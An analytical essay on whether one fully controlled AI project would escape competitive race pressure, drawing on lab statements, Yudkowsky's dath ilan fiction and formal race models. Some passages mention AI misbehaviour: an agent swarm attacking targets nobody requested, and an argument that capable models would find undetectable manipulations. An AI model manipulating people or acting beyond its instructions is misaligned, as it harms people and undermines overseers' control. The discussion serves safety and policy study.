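# Would a single, fully controlled AI project escape the pressure to race?

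## The claim and the terms it uses

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run one, and they compete. Many people who work on AI safety think this competition is a large part of the danger, and that careful development would be easier if one well-funded actor controlled the whole project and no race had begun. That actor could delay a training run for a year, or discard a model that behaved oddly, without a competitor overtaking it. It would spend most of the extra time on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend.

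Labs in late 2026 work under nearly the opposite conditions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, so it now has public shareholders to satisfy. The pace is also rising. METR, a nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The labs also can't see much of each other's precautions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) complains that the company makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards. If competition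 is what puts a cautious lab at a disadvantage, a lab's good intentions will have limited effect, and it is more promising to change the number of rivals or the rules that bind them.

### Terms

*Racing* means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a developer would choose to if no rival could get there first. For example, a lab is racing if it would test a new model for two weeks if it had no competitors, but tests it for only one because a competitor is about to launch. A lab that would move just as fast without rivals is not racing, even if it is reckless.

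*Race pressure* is the part of the incentive to hurry that exists only because of rivals. Suppose the safety staff at the same lab had asked for four weeks of tests, the sales department had talked them down to two, and the lab had then cut the tests to one week because of the competitor. Race pressure would explain only the last cut, so removing every rival would restore one of the three lost weeks.

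A lab's *safety cost* is the time, money or capability it gives up to make a system safer. Some writers call this the safety tax or alignment tax. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance. The capability those engineers would otherwise have built was a safety cost. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", in a passage quoted by the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026). A lab without competitors would give up the same capability without falling behind a rival.

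A *lead* is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs about six to seven months behind American ones. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow American work closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models or copying efficiency gains that others have proven. The length of a lead therefore depends partly on how much of the leader's work rivals can see and use.

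A *single project* is an effort with no rival close enough to affect its decisions, either within a country or worldwide. A government that merged all its domestic labs would have a single project at home, but not worldwide if a foreign lab were six months behind. An imagined rival can matter as much as a real one, because a project that expects a competitor next year may start to hurry now.

*Full control* means that one decision-maker can in practice set a lab's pace, methods, releases and stops, and make the lab carry out those decisions. A chief executive who can order a halt to the largest training run still lacks full control if the investors can replace her the next morning with someone who restarts it.

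### Three conditions in one phrase

Describing a project as one well-funded actor with no race conflates three conditions: having no rival, having ample resources, and having full control. Each can hold without the other two. For example, a university group with a new way of training AI that nobody else believes in has no rival, but its grant pays for only a few weeks of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that training takes), and three funders must each approve every experiment. A listed company with tens of billions in the bank has ample resources, but two competitors are three months behind it and its board can dismiss a chief executive who slows down. A founder who owns every share of her ten-person start-up has full control, but she can afford to train only small models, and a dozen similar firms compete for her customers.

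Money does not always get a project everything else it needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, discussed an example in a chat with mostly anonymous guests, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He wanted to run sizeable machine-learning projects in secret, with trustworthy people, and thought nobody at the time could do this. One guest replied that more money would solve the shortage of compute. Finding skilled people who could be trusted was a separate bottleneck.

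### The argument

Written out in full, the claim has five premises:

1. Rivals cause most of the hurry at frontier labs.
2. Without rivals, a lab would spend the time it gained on safety.
3. A controller could make the lab do so.
4. Time and control together would lower the risk.
5. Someone can bring such a situation about.

Premises 1 to 4 support the comparison that careful development would be easier in that situation than in the present one. Premise 5 is needed only for the practical conclusion that somebody should try to create a single project, so one can consistently accept the comparison and reject that conclusion.

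Premise 1 is supported by the judgements of a participant in the race and an observer, neither of whom measured anything. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute, and in November he called that race "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The commentator Dave Karpf, a critic of Amodei, agrees with him on this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. A company with no rivals would already have the market, but it might still have to impress investors. The premise would be false if a lab with no close rival hurried about as much as labs do now, and it might do so for other reasons. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which is a reason for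 speed unrelated to competitors. Yudkowsky, in the 2021 chat, expected many builders to press on because they thought AGI would be "super neat" or very profitable and because they did not expect it to destroy the world.

Labs create race pressure as well as face it, which is why formal models of races treat each lab's caution as depending on the others' choices. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is to show by example that responsible practice can succeed commercially. Being ahead makes the example stronger, but he concedes that it also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a bad tradeoff because he believes Anthropic's racing induces others to race and its safety practices are still far from adequate.

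Premise 2 concerns what a lab would want if it had no competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, at least one lab already makes some sacrifices for safety under competition, and it would presumably make more without it. Outsiders can do little to check this. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original start date of its next training run and the delay, and that the company still released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Evidence against the premise would be a lab that gained a comfortable lead and used it to build more capability or more products.

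Premise 3 would fail only if someone could override or evade the controller's orders. Investors might replace the controller, a government might countermand the order, or staff might take the methods elsewhere. Yudkowsky thought leaks were close to inevitable in an ordinary company, because if 150 people know an idea, some of them will talk about it over a beer with outsiders present. Full control of a lab also does not guarantee control of its models. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. A more obedient workforce would not by itself have made the agents more obedient.

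Premises 2 and 3 depend on each other. If a lab already wants to spend its time on safety, the controller has little need to force it. Otherwise, whether it does so depends on what the controller wants, and premise 3 establishes only what the controller could do.

The deepest disagreement is over premise 4. Amodei and Yudkowsky have both asked what extra time would be for. Amodei thinks there was no good answer in 2023, when people first called for a pause, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught little about dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment.

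When someone suggested that public fear might slow the research, Yudkowsky asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He assumed that the nearest competitor would be between three months and two years behind, and that alignment would take longer than that, because success with weak models is little evidence of success with strong ones. Developers can train a model to stop manipulating people only in cases where people can spot the manipulation. He argued that a far more capable version of that model would use its general ability to plan and to predict human behaviour to find manipulations that nobody can spot and that the earlier training never covered. One of the guests disagreed, and expected that a system that was going to turn on its makers would first show signs that attentive developers would catch. The value of a year without rivals depends heavily on who is right, and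 neither Amodei nor Yudkowsky offers a measured relation between months of alignment work and risk. Several years of well-funded work on capable models without progress would be strong evidence against the premise.

Premise 4 could also fail because control may add a risk of its own. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and it rejects a race that leaves one company as the sole winner. As a competitor, OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the concern doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. Karpf, who has no lab to defend, wants society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. A single project might make an accident less likely but make it easier for a few people to abuse the resulting AI, so the premise is true only if the total risk goes down.

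Premise 5 is false if no route leads to a single project, or if every route sets off the race it was meant to prevent. Yudkowsky feared something like the second case, because officials could turn public alarm about AI into an argument that their own country must build it first. Amodei considers even a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He and OpenAI both favour a common rule, meaning a limit on the pace of development that binds every lab at once. This would reduce race pressure without reducing the number of rivals. Anyone who argues for a single project therefore has to show that it would do better than both a common rule and the present race.

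### The world with one hidden base

Yudkowsky has written fiction about a world, dath ilan, where the argument holds. The forum post *how dath ilan coordinates around solving ai alignment* collects the relevant passages. A few generations before the story, the highest of the Keepers, people whose job is to think carefully about dangerous ideas, calls together the planet's legislators and tells them that the universe is more dangerous than anyone had hoped. She asks for slowdowns and halts on several major technologies, with electronic surveillance far beyond anything people had considered allowing. She also asks that roughly a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, pretend to burn out or retire and then work on a secret project under maximum security. In another piece, a visitor from dath ilan recalls that computing there stalled about ten years before he left, and he is fairly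 sure it could have gone faster if the authorities had wanted it to. In the 2021 chat, only one hidden base on the planet makes powerful computers, which makes dath ilan the pure case of a single project.

In dath ilan, the project has no rival, its resources are enormous, and its controllers' decisions hold, so it can take as long as it needs. One character mentions a 97 per cent forecast that the frozen dead will one day return to life. According to the forum post, Yudkowsky confirmed the implication that he thinks dath ilan would solve alignment in 97 per cent of cases. An author's estimate about a world he invented is no evidence for premise 4. It does clarify his view, because the delays he scorned on Earth were of months or a couple of years, whereas dath ilan has generations.

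The story gets to this point by assuming away most of what makes the problem hard. One legislature governs the whole planet, so no foreign state can refuse. Its 324 representatives are in effect asked to reorder their civilisation on trust, because the Keeper thinks explaining her reasons at that stage would itself be risky. The surveillance works. The Keepers are honest, though a character concedes that corrupt Keepers could steer the whole civilisation, since what they oppose mostly does not happen. The halt also comes early, in a society where people do not discuss advanced machine intelligence in public. Earth's labs, by contrast, have already published a great deal. Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that a lab which starts keeping secrets only in the final months will find that "almost all the prerequisites will already be out there", and that others will then need perhaps three months to catch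 up.

Yudkowsky did not offer dath ilan as a plan. He had told the chat that the main obstacle was technical, and a guest objected that humanity's inability to refrain from building AGI sounded like a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the hidden base and added that "Earth was never going to go down that route". He said the problem was technical relative to any level of coordination he found remotely plausible. The two therefore differed mainly over how much coordination to treat as possible. In a preface later added to the transcript, Yudkowsky passed on a reminder from the researcher Andrew Critch that pessimism like his can be self-fulfilling, because people who believe coordination is impossible will not try to coordinate.

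## Why rivals make a lab hurry

Amodei and Karpf both blame competition for the pace at frontier labs, but neither explains how a rival would change the plans of a lab that wants to be careful. Economists and game theorists have explained this with small mathematical models. These models can show which assumptions make premise 1 true, but not whether those assumptions hold for Anthropic or OpenAI. The results depend heavily on what the modeller thinks a lab would want if it had no rivals.

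### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Later writers have extended the model several times. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

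If all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the top two matter, and the leader's safety level depends on its margin in capability over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which would give the runner-up a working AI with probability of about s − Δ. If the runner-up stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s from the leader's success. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can take precautions up to Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With a margin of 0.3 over a bitter rival (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70 per cent. With a margin of 0.6 it is 40 per cent, and a leader whose margin is at least e can choose total safety.

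Halving the hostility has the same effect on the leader as doubling its margin. Adding teams has the opposite effect, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. With μ = 1 and every capability known, the formula gives an average disaster probability of 67 per cent for two fully hostile teams and 83 per cent for five. Reducing hostility to 0.5 lowers these figures to 42 and 67 per cent, so making five fully hostile teams half as hostile helps about as much as removing three of them. Extra teams reduce the risk in only one case. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, so if capability matters enough, extra teams make a weak team less likely to win.

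Firms might be able to reduce hostility without merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by having every firm promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The losers then lose less, which lowers the effective value of e. For example, if firms pledge half the prize and value donated money 80 per cent as much as money they keep, a leader with a margin of 0.3 over a bitter rival can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.54. The promise has to be credible, but a winner powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings might break it.

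A lone team in this model would choose total safety, because the only downside of precautions is falling behind rivals. The model therefore assumes premise 1 and can't be used to test it. It explains how rivals could lead a careful team to take fewer precautions, but not how much of a real lab's hurry they cause.

### Knowing where the rivals stand

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two very hostile teams and μ = 2, if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose total safety and the probability of disaster is zero. The probability rises to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows both, because two teams that learn they are nearly equal both have a strong reason to cut precautions. Total ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but knowing both capabilities can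 be safer than knowing only one's own when hostility is low and capability matters little.

Part of this result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a rule under which the leader will probably win but may lose. A parameter m sets how decisive a small lead is. With a performance lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52 per cent of the time if m = 1 and 99 per cent if m = 50. Public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races it lowered the risk on average, because teams that found they were far apart competed less, and this outweighed the corner-cutting by teams that found they were close.

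This average covers races in which nobody knows beforehand how close the teams are. Frontier labs already know the bad news that they are rarely more than a few months apart. More precise figures would be most likely to do harm if the labs believed that a lead of a few weeks would decide who dominates the market. Wrong beliefs about a rival can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

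Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's precautions matter too, and the more they matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then partly a public good, so each side is tempted to leave the precautions to the other.

### The value of a month

In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs prefer rewards sooner, which gives them a reason to hurry even without rivals. Race pressure can therefore be compared with this impatience. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research throughout the period, and a lab that spends a larger share reaches the end sooner.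 A catastrophe caused by any lab's AI wipes out what every lab stood to gain.

Slowing down gives safety research more time, so labs reach each level of capability knowing more about how to make it safe. But they also spend longer running models that are already dangerous. Gan combines the two effects in the *value of a month*, V, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, H. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to H = 1.39. If V is 8.3 per cent a month, another month of delay lowers H by 0.083, and the probability falls to about 73 per cent.

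Now take one of N labs, all moving at the same pace, and suppose it considers one more month of delay. Its rewards come a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. It also loses a month to its rivals, which lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize and costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs together stand to gain. In return, the delay makes everyone safer. But each lab's models carry only one Nth of the total danger, so a delay by one lab lowers the cumulative hazard by only V/N. The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying through by N gives the condition

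V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. It has three parts:

- *Discounting* contributes r.
- The *hazard externality* contributes (N − 1)r. It arises because a lab bears the whole cost of its own waiting but ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others.
- The *contest* for the prize contributes κ(N − 1)π.

A rule that delays every lab at once lowers the hazard by the full V and does not change any lab's chance of winning the prize, so the rule's hurdle is only r.

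Gan's main calibration has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 a month and π = 0.5. With this κ, a lab with a one-year head start over two level rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Discounting adds 0.25 percentage points to the hurdle, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5, for a total of about 8.3 per cent a month. The common rule's hurdle is 0.25 per cent, so a month of delay must be 33 times as valuable before a racing lab will accept it. In the calibration, a month of delay is worth more the faster the labs are going, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

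Setting N = 1 in the formula suggests what would happen with no rivals, although this goes beyond Gan's game, which assumes two or more labs. N − 1 is then zero, so the contest and the hazard externality both vanish and only r remains. This implies that a lone lab would develop at exactly the pace of a common rule. About 97 per cent of the racing hurdle would then be race pressure, and the remaining 3 per cent would be ordinary impatience, which a lone lab keeps.

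| Situation in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

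In the case with no contest, the labs still choose their speeds separately, but a lottery awards the prize.

In this model, the probability of catastrophe falls by 22 percentage points when the number of racing labs drops from three to two. Removing the last rival would lower it by another 47 points if a lone lab would match the common rule. Mergers that stopped at two labs would then achieve less than a third of the possible reduction, so anyone who uses the model to argue for a single project should want no rivals to remain.

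### What a careful lab can do alone

Amodei hopes that Anthropic can influence the field by example. Gan tests a simple version of this by holding one lab to the common rule's pace while the other two respond as they like. The rivals cut the share of their compute they use for research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves when it binds all three labs. Milder restraint does about as well in relative terms, since one lab that uses 10 per cent of its compute for research achieves 30 per cent of the gain from a rule that holds every lab to 10 per cent.

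Even this much help from rivals isn't guaranteed. A lab that slows down changes its rivals' chances of winning, and they may respond by speeding up. When a lab slows down only slightly, whether its rivals speed up or slow down depends on the size of the prize compared with what a losing lab keeps. The main calibration happens to lie exactly on the boundary between the two, where rivals don't respond.

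Racing also reduces the benefit of safety work. Gan assumes that labs spend 5 per cent of their compute on safety. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent, the racing labs would take compute from their customers to raise the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. With the same safety spending under a common rule, it would be 4 per cent. Labs also go faster when more productive safety research lowers the danger, which cancels roughly 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026 to have little effect on speed, since it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the pace of development.

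In the model, race pressure would disappear even with several labs if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All of them would then work from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so the hurdle would again be r. In practice, publication comes with delays, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the domestic labs publish.

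### How far to trust the numbers

The contest makes up more than nine tenths of the racing hurdle, but its share of the risk depends on whether it is removed before or after each lab is made to count all the danger its own research adds. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 points that separate racing from a common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. If labs are first made to count all the danger, the probability falls to 33 per cent with the contest still running, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger from its own speed gives three times as much weight to every private advantage of speed, including the prize. The split is important for choosing between policies but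 matters less for premise 1, because both forces come from having rivals.

The assumed level of danger matters more. Gan takes the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, but also reports a case where full-speed development carries a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe. In that case, the racing hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe from 25 to about 4 per cent. The contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if one removes it first, 20 per cent if second, and 44 per cent on average.

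When the danger is lower still, with a full-speed probability below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to make three labs spend at least half their compute on research, even without a contest. Gan notes that the value of a month at that pace is proportional to the cumulative hazard. By the same proportion, if the probability were below about 4 per cent, even a lone lab with this discount rate would have no reason to go slower than the three racing labs do in the main case. Someone who thinks the danger is that small should expect much less from removing rivals than someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's figure.

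These results are illustrative. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, and chooses κ so that the model reproduces this. The contest therefore has to account for all the speed that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain. If real labs hurry partly for reasons unrelated to rivals, κ would include that hurry and overstate the effect of competition. The calibration shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs had no reasons to hurry beyond these three, so it isn't independent evidence for premise 1.

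The model also leaves out what labs earn from their customers during the takeoff period, so it understates the cost of waiting. Under the common rule, the labs do almost no capability research for nearly six years, yet their compute keeps doubling every six months and ends up about 2,900 times as large as at the start, which somebody would have to pay for. The model also omits losses to people outside the labs. A lone lab would weigh its own ruin in full but could still ignore everyone else's, so it might prefer a much faster pace than would be best for society.

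The case for delay also fails if safety research achieves nothing, because an extra month would then only prolong the exposure to dangerous models. V would be negative at every pace, and labs would not slow down, whether they raced or followed a common rule. Yudkowsky's question about what the delay is for applies to Gan's result as well, because the model's case for delay depends on a judgement, used as an input, that safety research is productive.

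### When two firms can hold back

In Gan's model, each lab picks one pace and keeps it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the leading firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by β. Each firm can race at top speed or pace itself by staying level with the threshold.

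In the simplest version, the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. In between, pacing and racing at all times can both be equilibria. For example, if g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1, λ = 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, each firm earns more when both pace (0.40 per unit of its initial profit) than when both race (0.34). But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does better by racing too. In this middle range, whether a firm hurries depends on what it expects its rival to do, not just on whether it has one.

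Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse a lone firm, but their profit function poses a problem for premise 1. With the same numbers and no rival, racing is worth 0.53 to the firm and pacing 0.50, so it races. Two firms can sustain pacing when λ is at least 0.5, but a lone firm would prefer to pace only if λ were at least (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example. The thresholds differ because when two firms pace together, each gives up some of its own growth but benefits from the other's slowness, while a lone firm gives up growth and gets only safety in return.

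Gan's formula gives the opposite result, largely because it assumes the labs earn no income along the way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every advance immediately increases profits, whether or not a rival exists. A real lab without rivals would probably fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much it could earn from each new AI model when its customers had no alternative.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can develop a model internally before anyone else sees it can build a lead before its rival responds, so it gains more from cheating. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may survive only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but their teams choose a safety level once and never see what the others did. Two firms trying to keep an implicit bargain, by contrast, need to know when the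 other has broken it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives better support to premise 1. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation can improve welfare in some of the situations studied. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical level. An argument about one *well-funded* actor therefore can't assume that ample funding by itself reduces the risk.

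### What people do in a race

Firms may not behave like the players in any of these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave by pairing participants and having them choose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. A Safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also increased the participant's own risk of a setback, which applied only if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

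The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 per cent as with 60 per cent, and their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose these analyses after seeing the first results, so the findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

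The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so (regression coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64, p = 0.002 and 0.001). The effect of position in the race was less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one full analysis (coefficient −0.30, p = 0.048). In the other full analysis, which left out the participant's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.24, p = 0.113).

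The effect of being ahead or behind also depended on what the participant had just done. For someone who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that being ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again. It is therefore too simple to say that falling behind drives unsafe development. The data fit better with the idea that caution tends to last while both sides are cautious, and that players who are behind are more likely to abandon it.

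A laboratory game can show that people respond to an opponent's recklessness even when the rules and payoffs stay the same, which supports the basic mechanism in the race models. But we can't infer from it how strongly a company would respond, because a frontier lab makes decisions through boards, investors and safety teams, and it can negotiate with its rivals or lobby for a common rule. Another difference is that players who chose Unsafe endangered only their own winnings, whereas in Gan's hazard externality one lab's catastrophe ruins the others too.

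The design has a more basic limitation as a test of premise 1, because every participant had an opponent. The experiment compared participants who were ahead with those who were behind, and those facing cautious opponents with those facing reckless ones. To measure how much rivals make people hurry, it would also need a group with the same choices, payoffs and risks but no opponents. Some of that group would presumably have made unsafe choices too, since these paid more in every round even without the race.

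## How much a lead can replace having no rival

A lab that is far enough ahead may be able to act as though it had no rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a large enough margin chooses total safety even when the teams behind it are hostile.

How large a lead a lab needs depends on how long a delay it is considering. A lab with a six-month lead can add two weeks of tests to a launch almost as freely as if it had no rivals. But if it wants to stop for two years to work out a safer training method, its rivals will overtake it long before it finishes, so it faces the same pressure to race as an ordinary competitor.

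### Time, capability and rankings

A lead is a length of time, and it depends on both the gap in capability and how fast the rival is improving. Suppose the best model scores 12 points more than its nearest rival on some index. If the rival gains two points a month, the lead is six months. If the rival starts to gain four points a month, the same gap is a lead of only three months. If Anthropic's rivals have doubled their pace over the past year, as METR thinks Anthropic has, a given gap in capability now amounts to a lead about half as long as it did a year ago.

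Rankings are even less informative. If two equally advanced labs each release their best model every four months, with the releases two months apart, each new model tops the ranking until the other lab's next release. Both labs then spend half of every year at the top, although neither is ever ahead in research. Rankings can also miss a real lead, since a lab that keeps its best model for internal use may be months ahead of a rival that tops every public ranking.

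Amodei has remarked that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is an informed estimate of their leads in time, not a measurement, because he knows what his own lab has not released but presumably knows much less about the others.

### How much delay a lead buys

Suppose a lab is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its rivals' pace. If we measure capability in months of the rivals' progress, the lab starts at L and gains f each month, while the rivals start at 0 and gain 1. After t months the lab is at L + ft and the rivals are at t. These are equal when

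t = L/(1 − f).

A lab with a six-month lead stays ahead for six months if it stops completely (f = 0), and for twelve months if it continues at half pace (f = 0.5).

A lab with a six-month lead can delay its own progress by six months before a rival catches up, and it can choose only how to spread that delay. At half pace, the lead lasts 12 months. The lab makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it ends up six months behind where it would have been at full speed. A complete stop uses up the lead in six months and causes the same delay. In general, if the lab works at a fraction f of full speed while the rival works at full speed, a lead of L lasts L/(1 − f), and the delay is (1 − f) × L/(1 − f) = L.

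The choice may still matter, because a lab that stops spends the whole six months studying the model it already has, while a lab at half pace spends them on a series of more capable ones. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives a reason to prefer half pace, which is that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been intertwined with general progress in AI. For instance, researchers could only start monitoring models' written reasoning once models reasoned in writing. But if the lab's current model is already dangerous, half pace means building a more dangerous one before anyone understands the first problem.

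The formula also gives the slowest pace at which a lab can stay ahead for T months, which is f = 1 − L/T. With a six-month lead, a lab must keep to at least 75 per cent of its rivals' pace to stay ahead for two years, and at least 90 per cent to stay ahead for five. A lead therefore allows a lab to stop briefly or to work slightly slower for a long period, but not to stop for long.

A lab acting alone would need a lead of 12 to 24 months to gain the extra year or two for alignment that Amodei hopes for. That is several times the lead he thinks US labs have over one another. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks that even two years would fall well short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China could cover.

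### How a lead leaks away

The arithmetic so far assumes that rivals make all their progress themselves. In practice, they can also steal, read or imitate the leader's work. Here is what some simple assumptions do to a six-month lead:

| What the rivals gain | Leader stops | Leader continues at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| A published method that saves them two months | 4 months | 8 months |
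| Imitation that makes them 1.5 times as fast throughout | 4 months | 6 months |
| The leader's best model, stolen on the first day | 0 months | 0 months |

In the third case, the leader's pace also affects the total delay. If rivals move at g times their original pace, the leader stays ahead for L/(g − f) months. With g = 1.5, stopping gives four months of delay, but slowing to half pace gives only three, because the rivals have longer to benefit from imitation. The last row is somewhat too pessimistic, since someone who steals a model doesn't necessarily know how to build the next one.

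Imitation can also help a leader that slows down, because a rival that relies on copying has less to copy once the leader stops releasing things. If the rival's pace fell to 0.8 times the original, a leader that stopped would stay ahead for 7.5 months instead of six. Rivals also slow down in Gan's model, but for a different reason. They respond to one lab's restraint by somewhat reducing their own research.

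Labs can therefore lengthen a lead without developing any faster. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese labs would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another lab's outputs without permission). Such measures are a more attractive way to gain months for safety work than faster research, because they don't bring dangerous capabilities any closer.

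### Plans for different amounts of time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) asks what developers should do with different amounts of time, and orders the plans by how much political will they require. The later plans aim for a handoff, the point at which people turn over further AI development, including safety work, to AI systems.

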